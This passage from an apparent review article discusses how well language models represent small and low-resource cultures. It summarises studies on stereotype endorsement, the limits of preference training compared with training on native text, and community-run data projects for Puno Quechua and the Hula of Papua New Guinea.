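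Verma and colleagues used the list to test six leading models, and every one endorsed some of the stereotypes. For Kenya, in English, the endorsement rate ranged from 19.1 per cent for GPT-4o to 36.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were higher in the African language in 17 of the paper's 24 comparisons, although the researchers stress that they were often higher in English. The list also partly records what neighbouring groups say about each other. A Kenyan who reports a belief that the Kamba practise witchcraft may not be Kamba, and the list gives no more accurate description of the Kamba to replace it. The researchers say that nobody should use the list to declare a model free of bias.

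### Knowledge that preferences can't supply

Preference training can make a known answer more common, but it can't produce one the model has no chance of giving. *CARE*, by Guo and colleagues, has the best test of how much this matters. It compares ordinary models with versions that another team had trained further on Japanese text.

| Mark for Japanese culture | Original | Plus native preferences | Plus Japanese text | Plus both |
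|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

For every model, training on Japanese text helped several times as much as training on preferences. Some of that gain may come from instruction training in Japanese, which the other team also used. But the preferences helped Mistral more after further training on Japanese text, which fits the idea that raters' preferences help only if the model already has some relevant knowledge.

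The highland town doesn't have a large body of its own online writing, as Japan does, so asking a model for four diverse answers about it might produce a proud weaver, a wise elder, a masked dancer and a sunset. Zhang and colleagues say that models already have knowledge of different values but don't habitually express it. That is plausible for religious and secular condolences, but not for an unrecorded dispute about water rights. Looking up facts first, as Wan and colleagues did for historical pictures, has the same problem because there is no record to find.

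Ordinary life may be missing from the web even for well-documented cultures, because people write less about what everyone around them already knows. Chinese annotators knew the answers to 96 per cent of the *CARE* questions about social norms and all of those about everyday common sense, but the best pages from a Google search scored under 3 out of 10 on both. The scores were low partly because web pages seldom answer a question directly, but the same search did much better on proverbs, slang and named cultural items, which fewer of the annotators knew.

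New text would fill some of these gaps, but its owners may not want to give it away. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers have treated language as a raw resource and asked communities for intensive work without proper recognition, payment or control over the resulting models. Improving how chatbots describe the highlanders might therefore depend on more unpaid work from them. Several newer licences, such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, are meant to keep ownership with the community and let it decide how others use its language. According to the review, setting up such arrangements takes time and trust, which limits how quickly the collections can grow.

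### Text that a community collects for itself

Speakers of a language can help build a dataset without controlling how it is used. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes how speakers of a Quechua language in Peru recorded about 70 hours of speech and checked the recordings themselves. About half of the recordings had passed this check by publication. The project released everything under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, which makes it easy for developers to include Puno Quechua but leaves the speakers little say over what developers build.

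*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a website that the Hula of Papua New Guinea control and use to translate English sentences into their language, which has about 10,000 speakers. The project began in a WhatsApp group whose members were discussing whether AI could speed up a Bible translation. A member with a technical background built the site using AI coding tools, and it cost less than 20 US dollars to run. The group's administrators became its reviewers, and Hula living in cities contributed to a fund that pays translators in the village by the sentence.

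By early 2026, 77 translators and four reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs, the first 2,000 of them in two weeks. Reviewers approved 91 per cent of the sentences at the first attempt. Olewale and colleagues rank projects on a five-level scale of community involvement, from being consulted to running everything. They put this one at the top because the Hula started and designed it, run it and govern the data. They were rating their own project, and Olewale is Hula, but the details support the ranking.

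The project is good evidence that text can be collected without taking it from people, but it hasn't yet been shown to give models more knowledge of small cultures. Nobody has trained a model on the collection or compared such a model's portrayals of the Hula with an ordinary chatbot's. The collection is also small. At a typical eight words each, its English sentences total roughly 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Because the project starts from English sentences, it records how the Hula would say something, not what they would choose to say about themselves.

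The team hopes to add oral histories, traditional knowledge, place names and songs. These would give a model material from insiders, if the community agreed to let a developer use them. But a collection of only traditions could teach a model another version of "rich heritage". The translations already include everyday words, such as *ketolo* (kettle) and *lamepa* (lamp), which Hula speakers have borrowed from Tok Pisin, the country's common language.
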